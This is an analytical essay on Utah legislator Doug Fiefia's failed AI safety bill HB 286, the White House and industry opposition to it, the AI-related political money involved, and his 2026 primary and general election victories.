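TechNet, a lobbying group for technology executives, made a sharper criticism of the combination. Its regional director, Andrew Wood, told the committee that the bill "improperly conflates" child safety, which depends on how a company designs and runs a whole product, with highly technical safety requirements for frontier models. Wood said this made several provisions unworkable. But the drafters had kept the two apart, giving each its own plan, definitions and range of models. It is hard to see what would have been unworkable, and Cabrera's account of the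 hearing gives no example. Still, Fiefia could have put the two plans in separate bills. The White House might then have had to oppose a bill that was only about children, which would have been harder to reconcile with its assurances.

Some supporters thought the bill was conservative enough as it stood. About a dozen child safety groups wrote to legislative leaders that nothing in it "runs counter to the priorities of the Republican Party," according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026). The Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that led the effort, spent a few thousand dollars on digital billboards in downtown Salt Lake City telling Sacks to stay away.

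Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, told Deseret News that Fiefia's two bills blamed AI for much deeper mental health troubles among the young. He described the evidence as "speculative fears" and the experience of "a handful of unrepresentative users," and preferred to teach residents to make informed decisions. Frazier has a point that a few terrible cases are not much evidence of how often chatbots cause harm, though they give some idea of how bad the harm can be. HB 286's incident reports could have helped show how common it was.

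Frazier also worried that the bills could violate the First Amendment by controlling what information people get from AI. That objection applies to HB 438, the companion chatbot bill, which restricted some content for minors. HB 286 contained no such restriction, though a company might have argued in court that the state could not force it to publish a plan.

### Whether HB 286 would have driven AI out of Utah

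McCay's most serious charge was economic. The bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business," he told Riccardi. He was generally skeptical of anyone "trying to scare society into regulations," and observed that fire, the wheel, cars and the internet had not ruined society. (Governments did eventually regulate cars quite heavily, without driving anyone out of the car business.)

The thresholds make his prediction hard to believe. Nearly all of the bill's duties fell on very large developers above its computing and revenue cutoffs. KSL gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of its targets, and all three are based in California. Utah startups that build on their models were exempt. The bill also doesn't distinguish between companies with and without Utah offices, so a large developer could not have avoided its duties by moving a Utah office to Idaho.

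In 2025, California adopted SB 53, on which Fiefia modeled much of HB 286. Model Republic compared the two measures and found the same $500 million revenue threshold, the same duty to publish a safety plan and follow it, and the same deadlines for reporting incidents. Both penalize certain misleading statements about risk, and both allow the state to accept federal incident reporting rules in place of its own. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to something close to California's law.

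Large AI companies were fairly relaxed about the California law. Anthropic endorsed it, Meta called it a "positive step," and OpenAI was "really pleased" with the provision on federal rules. Sacks praised Hochul for bringing New York's law closer to California's. Model Republic concludes that he should have given Fiefia the same credit. That goes a little too far, because Sacks had also criticized the California law as part of the patchwork of state laws, and he could prefer a milder law in New York without wanting a third state to pass one.

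HB 286 went beyond California's law by requiring a child protection plan and giving whistleblowers broader protections. TechNet told the committee that the bill went "well beyond" both California and New York, with extra requirements and faster timelines. The complaint about timelines can't be about California's deadlines for incident reports if HB 286 set the same ones, but it may have been about the start date. HB 286 was to take effect on May 6, 2026, two months after the session ended, which would have left companies little time to write a child protection plan that no other state had required.

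A more plausible version of McCay's worry is that an executive choosing where to open an office might have taken HB 286 as a sign of stricter laws to come, even if the bill did not yet apply to the company. AI companies will put up with more from California, where much of their workforce lives, than from a state of fewer than four million people. Utah has also built a reputation for being easy to work with, through its AI office, which relaxes rules while companies test products. No one in the debate produced evidence that companies would react this way, and McCay claimed far more.

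Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore objected to regulating the development of AI models, but wanted the state to regulate how businesses use AI with consumers. He told Cabrera in December that rules on use can even help the industry, citing companies that had built therapy chatbots in Utah because they knew what state law allowed. Republican leaders feared that rules on development would push companies to look for laxer laws abroad. The White House framework of March 2026 made a similar distinction, asking Congress to preempt state laws that regulate AI development, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

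Fiefia defended HB 286 before the House committee, saying, "It doesn't touch development, which means it doesn't stifle innovation." He promised no content mandates, no government approval before release and no "micromanaging algorithms," and said he had already removed provisions that required a third-party audit and created safety protocol standards.

His three promises match the text, but the claim that it "doesn't touch development" does not. The public safety plan covered models that a company had not yet released. The company would have had to explain in the plan how it drew on national and international standards and the industry's best practices, and then follow the plan. These duties concern how a company develops AI, even though the company would have chosen most of the plan's content itself.

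Cullimore was therefore right that HB 286 crossed his line, but only slightly. The bill would have required companies to write down how they managed the dangers and then follow what they had written. It would not have dictated "how AI companies develop their models," which was how Deseret News summarized his fear.

Fiefia's two defenses of the bill also conflicted. To people worried about a patchwork of state laws, his allies could say that HB 286 was much like California's. But that similarity made the bill look worse to Senate Majority Leader Cullimore, who in December had named California, Colorado and New York among the states whose regulation of AI models could stifle innovation.

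Losing federal broadband money may have been a bigger risk to Utah's economy than AI companies leaving. The administration had threatened in the executive order to withhold that money from states over their AI laws. This threat is the best practical argument for having dropped the bill, but it concerns the consequences of defying the White House, not the merits of HB 286.

### The outside groups behind the bill

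The conservative Washington Examiner reported in *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* that two nonprofits had been "quietly stoking the flames" of the Republican fight in Utah.

Encode AI, which the activist Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 on January 14, five days before he unveiled HB 286. It paid for a poll on the bill and then for mass text messages that used the results and blamed the opposition on "an unelected White House bureaucrat." Revanur said in 2023 that Encode's main funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of the liberal billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Several Encode staff members had worked for Democrats.

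The Secure AI Project helped commission the poll. It also hired lobbyists, including Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, the main philanthropic vehicle of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major Democratic donor. This is a connection through staff and does not show who funds the Secure AI Project, which does not publish its donors.

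The Washington Examiner reported in an April follow-up, *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), that the same two groups were lobbying in Nebraska and Tennessee, where Republicans had introduced similar bills. The groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March, plus staff time.

Both groups answered that they were nonpartisan. Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, said Encode had worked with people "on both sides of the aisle to help craft smart policy" in Utah and had supported Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration on the Take It Down Act, a federal law against sexual deepfakes. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said the project was proud to support legislators of both parties. Fiefia did not respond to the Examiner's request for comment.

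The groups clearly had influence, as Billen more or less said, but it was hardly secret. Fiefia's press release introducing the bill quoted both organizations, and Deseret News reported in January that they had commissioned the poll. The Examiner added the donation, the lobbying and the text messages. The donation was large for a state legislative race, and its timing looks bad. It is less convincing as evidence that Encode bought the bill, since a bill that long must have been in preparation before January 14, and Fiefia had been arguing for state AI regulation since the spring of 2025. The similarity to the Nebraska bill suggests a common template, though both sponsors could have worked from California's law.

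HB 286 also had backers who were clearly not on the left, including Haskins, who argued for it in the Examiner's own opinion pages, and Toscano's Institute for Family Studies. The AI industry was also bringing outside money into state politics. Jenkins (2025) reported in September 2025 that three new super PACs, two of them funded by Meta, could spend more than $100 million through the 2026 elections. Utah Republicans had reason to ask who was funding each side, but the answer would not have settled whether large AI companies should publish safety plans. Fiefia would have done better to say so than to leave the Examiner's questions unanswered.

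### What Fiefia's defiance consisted of

Fiefia never broke with Trump in general. "I agree with a lot of what Trump says on taxes," he told the activists in Riverton. "I disagree with him on this." Even on AI, he began by playing down the conflict. In January he told Deseret News that he was "aligned with the goal of American AI leadership" and wanted to work with the administration, "not fight it." A week after the memo, which rejected his bill as unfixable in a single sentence, he told KUER that he saw the memo as the start of "a future partnership and dialogue."

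Fiefia became more combative after the bill died, though not consistently. In March he told KSL that he would work with industry to refine his approach, but told Bloomberg Government that the next bill might be stronger. By April he was describing the administration's position as "zero regulations on AI," which was an exaggeration. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the White House framework had asked Congress to preempt only state laws that impose "undue burdens."

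On June 16, a week before the primary, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a draft bill in Congress that would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast. After he won, he said that "the chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't," as quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Fiefia's defiance was narrow but lasting. He pressed on with a bill that White House officials had asked him to drop, publicly criticized the administration's AI policy, and kept AI regulation at the center of his politics when he could easily have let the issue go. He did not attack Trump personally or ask Republicans to choose between them, so voters who liked the president could vote for Fiefia without feeling much contradiction.

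### Florida, Louisiana and Missouri

Other Republicans who tried to regulate AI in 2026 met the same resistance. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis backed an "AI Bill of Rights" that would have given parents controls over minors' use of AI and barred AI systems from using people's likenesses without permission. The state Senate passed it overwhelmingly, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it to the floor, saying he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios. DeSantis responded by adding AI to the agenda of a special session in late April. AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri stalled because of the administration's resistance, according to Riccardi.

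Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards. He told Bloomberg Government that rank-and-file Republicans keep proposing AI rules because they believe in them, but that the White House only has to intimidate the few people who occupy "a choke point," such as a governor or a speaker. Florida fits this explanation well, although Perez may simply have agreed with the president. Utah fits it in part. The memo about HB 286 went to the Senate majority leader, and the bill never got a floor vote, but a majority of the Senate voted against HB 438 on the floor.

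Some Republican states did pass AI laws, including Texas, whose 2025 law, among other things, restricts AI-generated sexual material involving children and requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Its sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, was not worried about the White House. He thought legislators should ban things they "absolutely do not want" AI to do, rather than regulate what it "could theoretically do." HB 286's public safety plan dealt with what AI could do. Fiefia might have had an easier time with a bill like Capriglione's, but Florida's bill also addressed specific harms, and it failed despite the governor's support.

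DeSantis had far more power than Fiefia, a first-term state representative, and still could not overcome opposition from one speaker of his own party. Fiefia had no better way to overcome opposition from his leaders in the Legislature, but he was already running against a senator who was glad HB 286 had died, and Republican voters would decide that contest.

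## The campaign against McCay, from entry to final count

Fiefia entered the race at the last moment of January's week-long filing period. He had not yet unveiled HB 286, and the White House memo was more than a month away, so he did not run because of what later happened to the bill. McCay told KSL that Fiefia had agreed only weeks earlier to endorse him. If McCay is right, Fiefia changed his mind around the turn of the year and had not been planning the challenge for long.

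Fiefia risked losing his place in the Legislature by challenging McCay, because his House seat was also up for election in 2026. The day after the primary, he said many residents had wanted "a more accessible, community-focused senator," according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026). He said his win was not due to any particular dislike of McCay.

In July 2025 Vote Save America, a political group founded by veterans of the Obama administration, listed McCay among ten Utah Republicans whose seats it thought Democrats could win, though he eventually lost his to a fellow Republican. The group set aside $20,000 to help find challengers, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Vote Save America PAC invests to find Utah candidates* (2025). The only other senator on the list was Kirk Cullimore, who later received the White House memo about HB 286. Rob Axson, the state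 Republican chairman, dismissed the effort as "California money trying to buy influence."

A third Republican, Tracie Halvorsen, filed. She was eliminated at the convention, according to the State of Utah's *2026 candidate filings*, leaving two sitting legislators in the race.

### The meeting in Riverton

Riccardi's *Election 2026 Artificial Intelligence* describes a "cottage meeting," the Utah term for a small political gathering at someone's home, where Fiefia campaigned on April 9, a little over two weeks before the convention. About a dozen Republican activists met on a back deck in Riverton, McCay's hometown. They discussed dwindling water supplies, fraud by illegal immigrants and conspiracy theories about chemtrails, the condensation trails that some people believe are secret chemical spraying.

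Fiefia wanted to start with AI. "I know it sounds like 'Doug, this is all you talk about,'" he told his listeners, then predicted that it would be "our biggest fight." The presence of a national reporter writing about AI may have encouraged him, but his joke implies that they had heard him on the subject before.

The activists then asked him several questions about technology, including one about defying the Trump administration, which he answered by defending states' rights. At least some Republican activists in the district therefore knew about the dispute before the convention.

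Not all of them had made up their minds about AI. Brett Young, a structural engineer, told Riccardi that "none of us are really sure" whether to be scared of it or to expect it to improve their lives. Fiefia had worked at Google and could talk about the technology with some authority. That gave him an advantage with people like Young, who were not demanding a law on frontier models, and even with those who had no opinion on HB 286.

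A dozen activists on a deck are not a representative sample of the more than 10,000 people who later voted. Activists follow the Legislature more closely than most voters do and are more likely to know the White House's position on a state bill.

### Tax cuts and yard signs

McCay ran a more familiar Republican campaign. KSL reported that his mailers and billboards promoted tax cuts, a natural subject for the chairman of the Legislature's interim committee on revenue and taxation. But the message did little to distinguish him from Fiefia, a pro-business conservative whose platform did not include higher taxes.

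The candidates did disagree about AI. Fiefia wanted the state to regulate large AI developers, and McCay was glad that Fiefia's bill to do so had failed. But McCay said this in an interview with a national news agency, while his advertising was about taxes. Fiefia chose to talk about AI, so he could describe the issue to voters largely on his own terms, and he usually started with children.

Fiefia told KSL after the general election that more than 100 volunteers had knocked on doors, made phone calls and handed out yard signs during the campaign. That figure is his own and covers the autumn as well as the primary, but 100 volunteers is a lot of help in a district where about 7,000 votes won the nomination easily. He said he had also spent much of the year at town halls and meeting constituents.

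### An endorsement two days before the convention

On Wednesday, April 22, in the last week before the convention, the Washington Examiner published its second article on Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, the two nonprofits that had worked to pass HB 286. The article repeated that Encode had given money to Fiefia's campaign. On Thursday, Leading the Future endorsed McCay.

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs funded by AI executives and investors. It favors lighter rules and a single national standard. Its founding backers committed $100 million in August 2025. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the AI company Perplexity, Jenkins reported that September. At first the network planned to work in California, Illinois, New York and Ohio.

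By April, Leading the Future had expanded to state legislative races elsewhere. The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future* (2026) lists the 18 names on its first slate of state endorsements, all Republicans, with Democrats to follow. McCay was the only one from Utah. The slate also included Daniel Perez, the Florida House speaker who had refused to bring Ron DeSantis's AI bill to the floor.

The network's leaders have described the role of the states differently. Zac Moffatt, one of its strategists, said in April that states "play a critical role in getting this right." But Jesse Hunt, a spokesman, said that AI policy belongs at the federal level because it is hard to balance protection and innovation "on a state-by-state basis" (Jenkins 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). The two statements are compatible if the states' critical role is mainly to refrain from regulating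 AI, and McCay was a natural choice for a group with that view.

Delegates met in Orem two days later and gave Fiefia nearly 59% of the vote. Party rules required 60% for the nomination, so both he and McCay went on to the June primary.

A challenger can beat an incumbent at a Utah convention and still lose the primary by a wide margin. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Trump endorses Republican incumbents ahead of Utah's congressional primaries* (2026), State Representative Karianne Lisonbee "handily beat" Congressman Blake Moore at the 2026 convention. She then lost the primary to him by 13 points. Moore had also lost the convention and won the primary in an earlier election. Delegates are a small and unusually committed group, and ordinary Republican voters often disagree with them.

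District 18's voters, like its delegates, preferred Fiefia. His share was more than ten points higher among voters in June than among delegates in April, so his support extended beyond activists like those who had met him on the deck in Riverton.

### What is known about the money

It is unclear whether Leading the Future spent anything on McCay's behalf, though it could have afforded to. In August 2026, Jenkins described it as a $140 million network and reported that it had spent $8 million to keep Alex Bores, Fiefia's colleague on the Future Caucus task force, out of Congress.

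There is no sign of anything similar in District 18. According to Jenkins, AI companies and their allies had put more than $20 million into state-level races by August, most of it from Meta and Google, but the spending was concentrated in eight states that did not include Utah. Two weeks before the vote, Deseret News examined AI money in Utah's primaries and described spending only on congressional races. The endorsement may have brought McCay little beyond his name on a list, though this coverage could easily have missed a modest contribution or a few mailers.

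News coverage of the race does not report how much the candidates themselves raised in 2026 or who their main donors were. Their campaign finance filings should include this information. According to the State of Utah, candidates must report each contribution within 31 days, or within seven business days during the month before a contested convention or election.

The one contribution that the coverage does identify is the $10,000 that Encode AI gave Fiefia on January 14, less than a week after the filing period closed. So at least one AI safety group helped him directly, and early. Past fundraising gives some idea of how much that sum mattered:

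- Fiefia raised $240,015 for his 2024 House race, according to Ballotpedia. Encode's gift was about 4% of that.
- The three candidates for District 18 in 2022 raised $488,521 between them, according to Ballotpedia's page on the seat. The gift was about 2% of that.

If Fiefia's 2026 campaign cost about as much as his last one, Encode's money was welcome, but he could have run without it. That conclusion would change if other AI safety donors also gave, and only the state filings can rule that out.

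### The larger sums went to Congress

Both sides of the AI debate spent heavily in Utah that June. Deseret News counted more than $1.3 million from the two leading networks of AI super PACs, all of it in US House primaries.

Most of this came from the side that wants more safeguards. Defending Our Values, a Republican super PAC, spent nearly $880,000 on ads for Congresswoman Celeste Maloy. Its money comes from Public First Action, a nonprofit led by former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat. Public First Action had raised $80 million by June, and Anthropic has given it $40 million, according to Jenkins.

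On the other side, Think Big, part of the Leading the Future network, reserved $450,000 in television ads for Ben McAdams, a former congressman running in a Democratic primary.

Stewart had reasons to take an interest in Fiefia. He told Deseret News that he was "disappointed" by the White House's move to prevent state regulation, and his nonprofit supports state legislatures' work on AI. But Maloy had been his chief legal counsel in Congress, and after the White House blocked HB 286 she acted as a go-between for Utah lawmakers and the administration. Congress will also decide whether states can keep their AI laws, so a super PAC focused on preemption has good reason to spend on congressional races first.

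AI safety money and Trump's favor could also go to the same candidate, as they did in Maloy's race. Fiefia had the support of a much smaller AI safety group and no endorsement from Trump.

### How Fiefia used the AI industry's money

Fiefia was already criticizing the industry's political spending before he ran for the Senate. In September 2025, a few weeks after Leading the Future began, he and Monique Priestley, his Democratic co-chair on the task force, issued a joint statement against the new AI super PACs, Jenkins reported.

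During the campaign, Axios reported, Fiefia "leaned into" attacks on AI super PACs and on money from "tech oligarchs." He gained a local example on April 23, when Leading the Future, a network backed by some of the richest investors in Silicon Valley, endorsed McCay. Fiefia could cite the endorsement whether or not the network spent money in the district. It may have helped him more than McCay, although nobody has shown that many voters noticed it.

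A candidate who attacks tech money in general invites questions about his own donors. Fiefia had taken money from Encode, which had its own billionaire backer in Pierre Omidyar, and McCay could have asked why that billionaire's money was any better. Encode wanted large AI companies to accept more duties, while Leading the Future's backers stood to gain from having fewer. That distinction is fair, but it takes some explaining.

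The same attack did not work for two other candidates. Phil Lyman, who challenged Maloy, pointed to the ads that Defending Our Values had bought for her. "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner," he said. He lost by 31 points. Nate Blouin, who accused billionaires of trying to buy the Democratic nomination for McAdams, also lost. Large amounts of AI money had supported both winners.

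In New York, Bores lost his primary on the same day that Fiefia won, but came a close second. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Encode was on Bores's side of the argument, so Calvin had an interest in saying that the attacks had backfired. Bores also had nearly $19 million of support from other AI-focused groups, so voters' irritation alone cannot explain his rise. Fiefia's race had no advertising war of this kind, so it provides little evidence of how a state legislator would fare against an expensive industry campaign.

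### Trump stayed out of the race

On the evening of June 17, six days before the primary, Trump endorsed Utah's three Republican incumbents running for Congress, Moore, Maloy and Mike Kennedy. KSL NewsRadio reported no other endorsements, and there is no sign that he endorsed either McCay or Fiefia. Kennedy had no Republican opponent left by then, and Moore and Maloy both won their primaries.

Deseret News (2026) described Trump's endorsement record in that year's primaries as nearly perfect. Moore may have needed Trump's help, since he had lost badly among the delegates in April. Lisonbee answered that "no endorsement can overcome a terrible record," but Moore won.

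Most voters in District 18 had neither of the contested Republican primaries for Congress on their ballots. The State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026) records no votes in those primaries from Salt Lake County, which supplied 96% of the votes in the race between McCay and Fiefia. Very few of Fiefia's voters therefore had to decide, in the same primary, whether to follow the president's advice about another candidate.

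Fiefia's defiance was much less risky than it might have been. The White House opposed his bill in writing, but Trump did not tell Republicans to vote against him. They could vote for Fiefia because they agreed with him about AI or were tired of McCay, without going against anything Trump had asked of them. The primary shows that a Republican can survive a public quarrel with Trump's White House over AI policy. The race would have been much harder if Trump had endorsed McCay, and Fiefia might have lost.

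Presidents rarely get involved in state senate primaries, which is enough to explain Trump's silence. It need not mean that the White House had forgiven Fiefia or thought he was too popular to oppose.

### The primary result

Fiefia won the June 23 primary by 3,950 votes out of 10,126. The certified count was as follows:

| County | Fiefia | McCay | Fiefia's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Salt Lake | 6,762 | 2,956 | 69.6% |
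| Utah | 276 | 132 | 67.6% |
| **Total** | **7,038** | **3,088** | **69.5%** |

Fiefia won both parts of the district by at least about two to one. The small difference between the counties means little, because eight or nine votes in Utah County would have closed it.

McCay, a sitting senator, lost his primary by 39 points to a single opponent. Stuart Adams, the president of the Utah Senate, also lost his primary that night, but by only nine points in a three-way race.

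Turnout was low, however. The District 18 primary drew little more than half as many votes as the Adams contest, which received 17,913, according to the State of Utah. Republican turnout was 28.9% in the parts of Salt Lake County that had a primary, compared with 34.9% statewide. This may be partly because Republicans in those parts of the county had no congressional race to vote in. Any enthusiasm for AI regulation among the district's Republicans did not produce unusually high turnout.

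Fiefia's 7,038 votes were also fewer than a third of the 23,873 that McCay won in the 2022 general election. This is normal for a primary and does not make the result less valid. But it means that a fairly small group of committed Republicans removed McCay, and that most of the people who voted for him in 2022 did not take part.

McCay spent the next morning driving around the district to pull up his yard signs, as he does after every election. "I'm ending my legislative service and I have no regrets," he told The Salt Lake Tribune. He blamed the loss largely on voters' frustration with incumbents and the cost of living, and did not mention AI in the remarks the newspaper published.

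Fiefia had won only the Republican nomination, though Axios wrote that week that he had "won election to the Utah state Senate." He still had to face a Democrat, A. Dane Anderson, in November. In most years, the general election would have been a formality in such a Republican district.

### The general election

Fiefia beat Anderson in the general election on November 3, 2026, by about 55% to 45% in preliminary results. The state's Board of Canvassers has since unanimously certified the election, according to KSL's *Utah board votes unanimously to certify the midterm election results*.

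Republicans lost ground almost everywhere in Utah that night. *How the 'blue tsunami' swept through Utah's legislative map* (Schott, 2026) found that the party's legislative candidates ran about 17 points behind their usual vote, and that the shift was nearly as large in heavily Republican districts as in swing districts. Fiefia's 55% was about 11 points below McCay's share in 2022, when a third candidate also ran. As a share of the two-party vote, the drop was about 15 points.

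These figures start from different baselines, so they cannot show whether Fiefia did slightly better or worse than other Utah Republicans. But the shift was large and even enough to explain most of the drop in his margin without assuming that his position on AI lost him votes in November. There is also no sign that it won over enough Democrats to offset the swing.

Fiefia celebrated with a DJ and a balloon drop at a party he had planned as a thank-you to his volunteers, win or lose. He will be the first Tongan American in the Utah Senate. He talked to KSL mainly about his family and the example he hoped to set for young Polynesians. His priorities for office were keeping Utah affordable, strengthening parental rights, coping with rapid growth and protecting children online, where he argued that parents need help against "billion-dollar companies."

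## Why Republican voters chose Fiefia, and how much AI mattered

Fiefia made AI a centerpiece of his campaign, but when Utah reporters asked politicians, consultants and political scientists why he won his primary, he was apparently the only one who credited his work on AI. The others talked about prices, professional hockey, the state flag and how hard he had campaigned. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but some fit better with how other Republicans did that night and with the fact that Fiefia was already ahead in April.

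### What the candidates and observers said

Fiefia told The Salt Lake Tribune that he won by "listening." He heard most often about affordability, "smart growth" and protecting children online. He said his AI work had engaged voters even as it angered the administration: "When it comes to protecting our children, that will always resonate with Utahns." So even Fiefia treated AI as part of one of three issues, and he talked about children rather than the catastrophic risks that HB 286 also covered.

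McCay said voters were upset about the cost of gas, groceries and housing, and had elected a president who promised to bring costs down. His mailers were about tax cuts, which the Legislature had passed six years in a row. But constituents told him the cuts were too small to feel, and their property taxes were rising.

McCay also blamed a bill he had sponsored, which offered subsidies worth about $1 billion for a professional hockey team in downtown Salt Lake City. He said that when he agreed to carry it, the project was planned for the south end of the valley, which is much closer to his voters. He said "a lot of my constituents did not appreciate" a bill that benefited Salt Lake City instead of his district.

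Spencer Stokes, a veteran lobbyist and political consultant, thought McCay had lost a bloc of conservatives by pushing to change the state flag. Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, also mentioned the flag in KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary*. But he gave at least as much credit to Fiefia, whom he called young, energetic and very popular with his House constituents.

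Taylor Morgan, a political consultant, thought effort decided the race. In Utah News Dispatch's *Unpacking Utah's primary upsets* (2026), he said McCay "ran a very vanilla campaign" and Fiefia "outworked him and outsmarted him." KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* reports that Morgan did not think the result necessarily reflected hostility to incumbents, but that Leah Murray, a political scientist at Weber State University, saw a "real anti-incumbency wave," which she believed had brought out so many strong challengers.

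### Prices and the mood against incumbents

The congressional primaries suggest that anger about prices wasn't what defeated McCay. That anger should have hurt members of Congress at least as much, since they have more influence over the national economy than a state senator does, but Celeste Maloy won her primary with 65.7% of the vote and Blake Moore won his with 56.7%, according to the State of Utah. Jason Perry, who directs the University of Utah's Hinckley Institute of Politics, described the night as "federal stability, state level disruption" in FOX 13 News' *Why Utah incumbents learned a hard lesson on primary election night*. Trump had endorsed both members of Congress, but voters furious with him about the cost of groceries would have had little reason to take his advice.

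A Deseret News/Hinckley Institute poll put Trump's approval in Utah at an all-time low of 44% in April, and his support among Utah Republicans had fallen ten points, according to Michigan Public's *As Republican Party looks to future without Trump in office* (2026). This may have made it easier for a Republican like Fiefia to disagree with him, but it did not make opposing Trump a winning message. Maloy and her challenger, Phil Lyman, both supported the president and said little about him.

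A wave against state legislators fits the results better, but Senator Brady Brammer and Representatives Jordan Teuscher and Logan Monson, all sitting Republicans, won their primaries on the same day. Murray's version of the theory is harder to test because it is partly about who decides to run. It could explain why Fiefia ran against McCay, who says Fiefia had agreed to endorse him only weeks earlier.

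Utahns distrusted their politicians. In a survey for a 2024 brief, the Utah Foundation, a nonpartisan research group, asked whether the state's politicians were too beholden to special interests and "ignore the will of the people." The Salt Lake Tribune reports that 47% strongly agreed and 24% somewhat agreed. The foundation's *Majority of Utah voters agree politicians 'ignore the will of the people'* reports that Republicans were less likely than others to agree. The complaint was already common two years before McCay lost, so it cannot by itself explain why he lost when he did. Distrust probably made voters more willing to remove an incumbent, but they still needed a reason to act and a challenger they liked.

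### Stuart Adams and the Stratos data center

Senate President Stuart Adams was the most powerful Republican to lose that night, and a proposed data center was a major reason. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, wants to build the Stratos project on a 40,000-acre site in Box Elder County, in northwestern Utah. At full size it would use more than 7.5 gigawatts of power, twice Utah's peak consumption, and 619 million gallons of water, according to KSL's *New poll shows Utahns have soured on Box Elder data center*. The first phase would be one gigawatt. Opponents worried about energy, water and the shrinking Great Salt Lake.

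Adams chaired the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), the state body that advanced the project. *5 things to know about MIDA* (Knox and Cabrera, 2026) explains that the Legislature created it in 2007 to develop underused military land. It can issue bonds, levy taxes and decide how landowners may use land in its project areas. The governor appoints five of the board's seven voting members, and the Senate president and House speaker appoint one each. Adams had also accepted campaign donations from developers of MIDA projects. He said they were "entirely separate from any policy decisions."

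The order of events matters for deciding whether Stratos could have helped Fiefia:

- **March 25:** Box Elder County commissioners learn of the project from MIDA, by their own account, FOX 13 News reports.
- **April:** about 80 people attend a county meeting to protest, and officials postpone the discussion, according to TownLift (2026).
- **April 24:** MIDA's board approves the project area, according to the Utah Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project*.
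- **April 25:** Republican delegates meet in Orem and give Fiefia nearly 59% of their votes.
- **May 4:** the county commission consents to the project as hundreds protest.
- **June 1:** Adams asks O'Leary to cut the project area by 75%, in the Utah Senate's *President Adams Calls for 75% Reduction in Proposed Data Center Project Area* (2026).
- **June 23:** Adams, McCay and two of the county's commissioners lose their primaries.

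Fiefia therefore took his lead among the delegates just as the dispute was starting, before the county vote and the largest protests, so Stratos is very unlikely to have created that lead.

Adams led his district's delegate vote at the same convention with 54.8%, according to KSL's *Former congressman wins special election to Utah Legislature*, but won only 34.1% of the primary vote two months later. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because delegates chose almost entirely between him and Braden Hess, while Stephanie Hollist, who beat him, got on the ballot by gathering signatures. Still, the drop fits Cann's view that without Stratos, Adams would almost certainly not have faced a competitive primary. A consultant whose firm knocked on doors for Hollist said voters had first wanted to know what kind of Republican she was, but that the conversation turned to corruption after MIDA's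 decision.

Adams had other problems. He had faced a bipartisan backlash in 2025 over claims that he influenced a law inspired by a relative's criminal case. Morgan also pointed to fights over redistricting and public unions. Lee Perry, one of the defeated commissioners, said the data center alone decided his own race.

Moore's race for Congress gives some idea of how much Stratos could hurt a Republican who had not approved it. He did not oppose the project outright, and his challenger, Karianne Lisonbee, tried to make it a central issue. He won the district by 13 points but lost Box Elder County, where O'Leary planned to build the data center, by 59 votes. The project probably hurt him most there, but only enough to produce a near tie.

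McCay had no reported role in approving Stratos, and coverage of his race doesn't mention either candidate taking a position on it. The dispute may still have added to Fiefia's margin, since Hollist's consultant heard voters in several districts use data centers as an example of politicians ignoring them. But that is a much weaker connection than Adams had.

### Trevor Lee

Representative Trevor Lee's defeat has less to do with AI or data centers. He had already lost to Bob Stevenson, a county commissioner and former mayor of Layton, at the Davis County convention on April 18, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Lili Bitner wins big at Davis County Republican Convention* (2026). Earlier that week, House Speaker Mike Schultz said lawmakers had asked the attorney general to investigate allegations of fraud and bribery against Lee, The Salt Lake Tribune's *Embattled Utah Rep. Trevor Lee loses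 county GOP convention* (2026) reported. Lee has disputed the accusations and blamed his loss on constant personal attacks and on The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which opposed his bill on benefits for immigrants.

McCay won 30.5% in his primary, slightly less than Adams (34.1%) and Lee (about 35%). Adams and Lee had obvious troubles of their own, but McCay had no comparable scandal and no data center. Even if a common mood hurt all three, as the similar figures might suggest, something about District 18 must also have hurt McCay.

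### The flag, the hockey bill and Fiefia's hard work

Stokes's explanation suggests that McCay should have been weakest among the most committed conservatives, who were angriest about the flag. The delegates are the nearest thing to a test of this, and McCay did better with them, at about 41%, than he did with ordinary primary voters. The flag may have cost him votes, but it does not explain why the wider Republican electorate rejected him more heavily than the activists did. (Delegates may have had other reasons to stay with a senator they knew.)

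The hockey bill is a more convincing local grievance, partly because McCay brought it up himself, and a losing candidate would find it easier to blame the national mood than his own bill. The grievance also fits Fiefia's report that residents wanted a senator more focused on their community. No one has measured how many votes McCay lost over the bill.

Morgan's explanation, that Fiefia worked harder, is plausible but hard to disprove, because winning candidates usually look hardworking afterward. The Utah County result supports it slightly. Fiefia's House district lies entirely in Salt Lake County, so he did not represent the Utah County voters in Senate District 18, yet he did almost as well with them as with Salt Lake County voters. There were few of them, but the result suggests that he could win over people who were not already his constituents.

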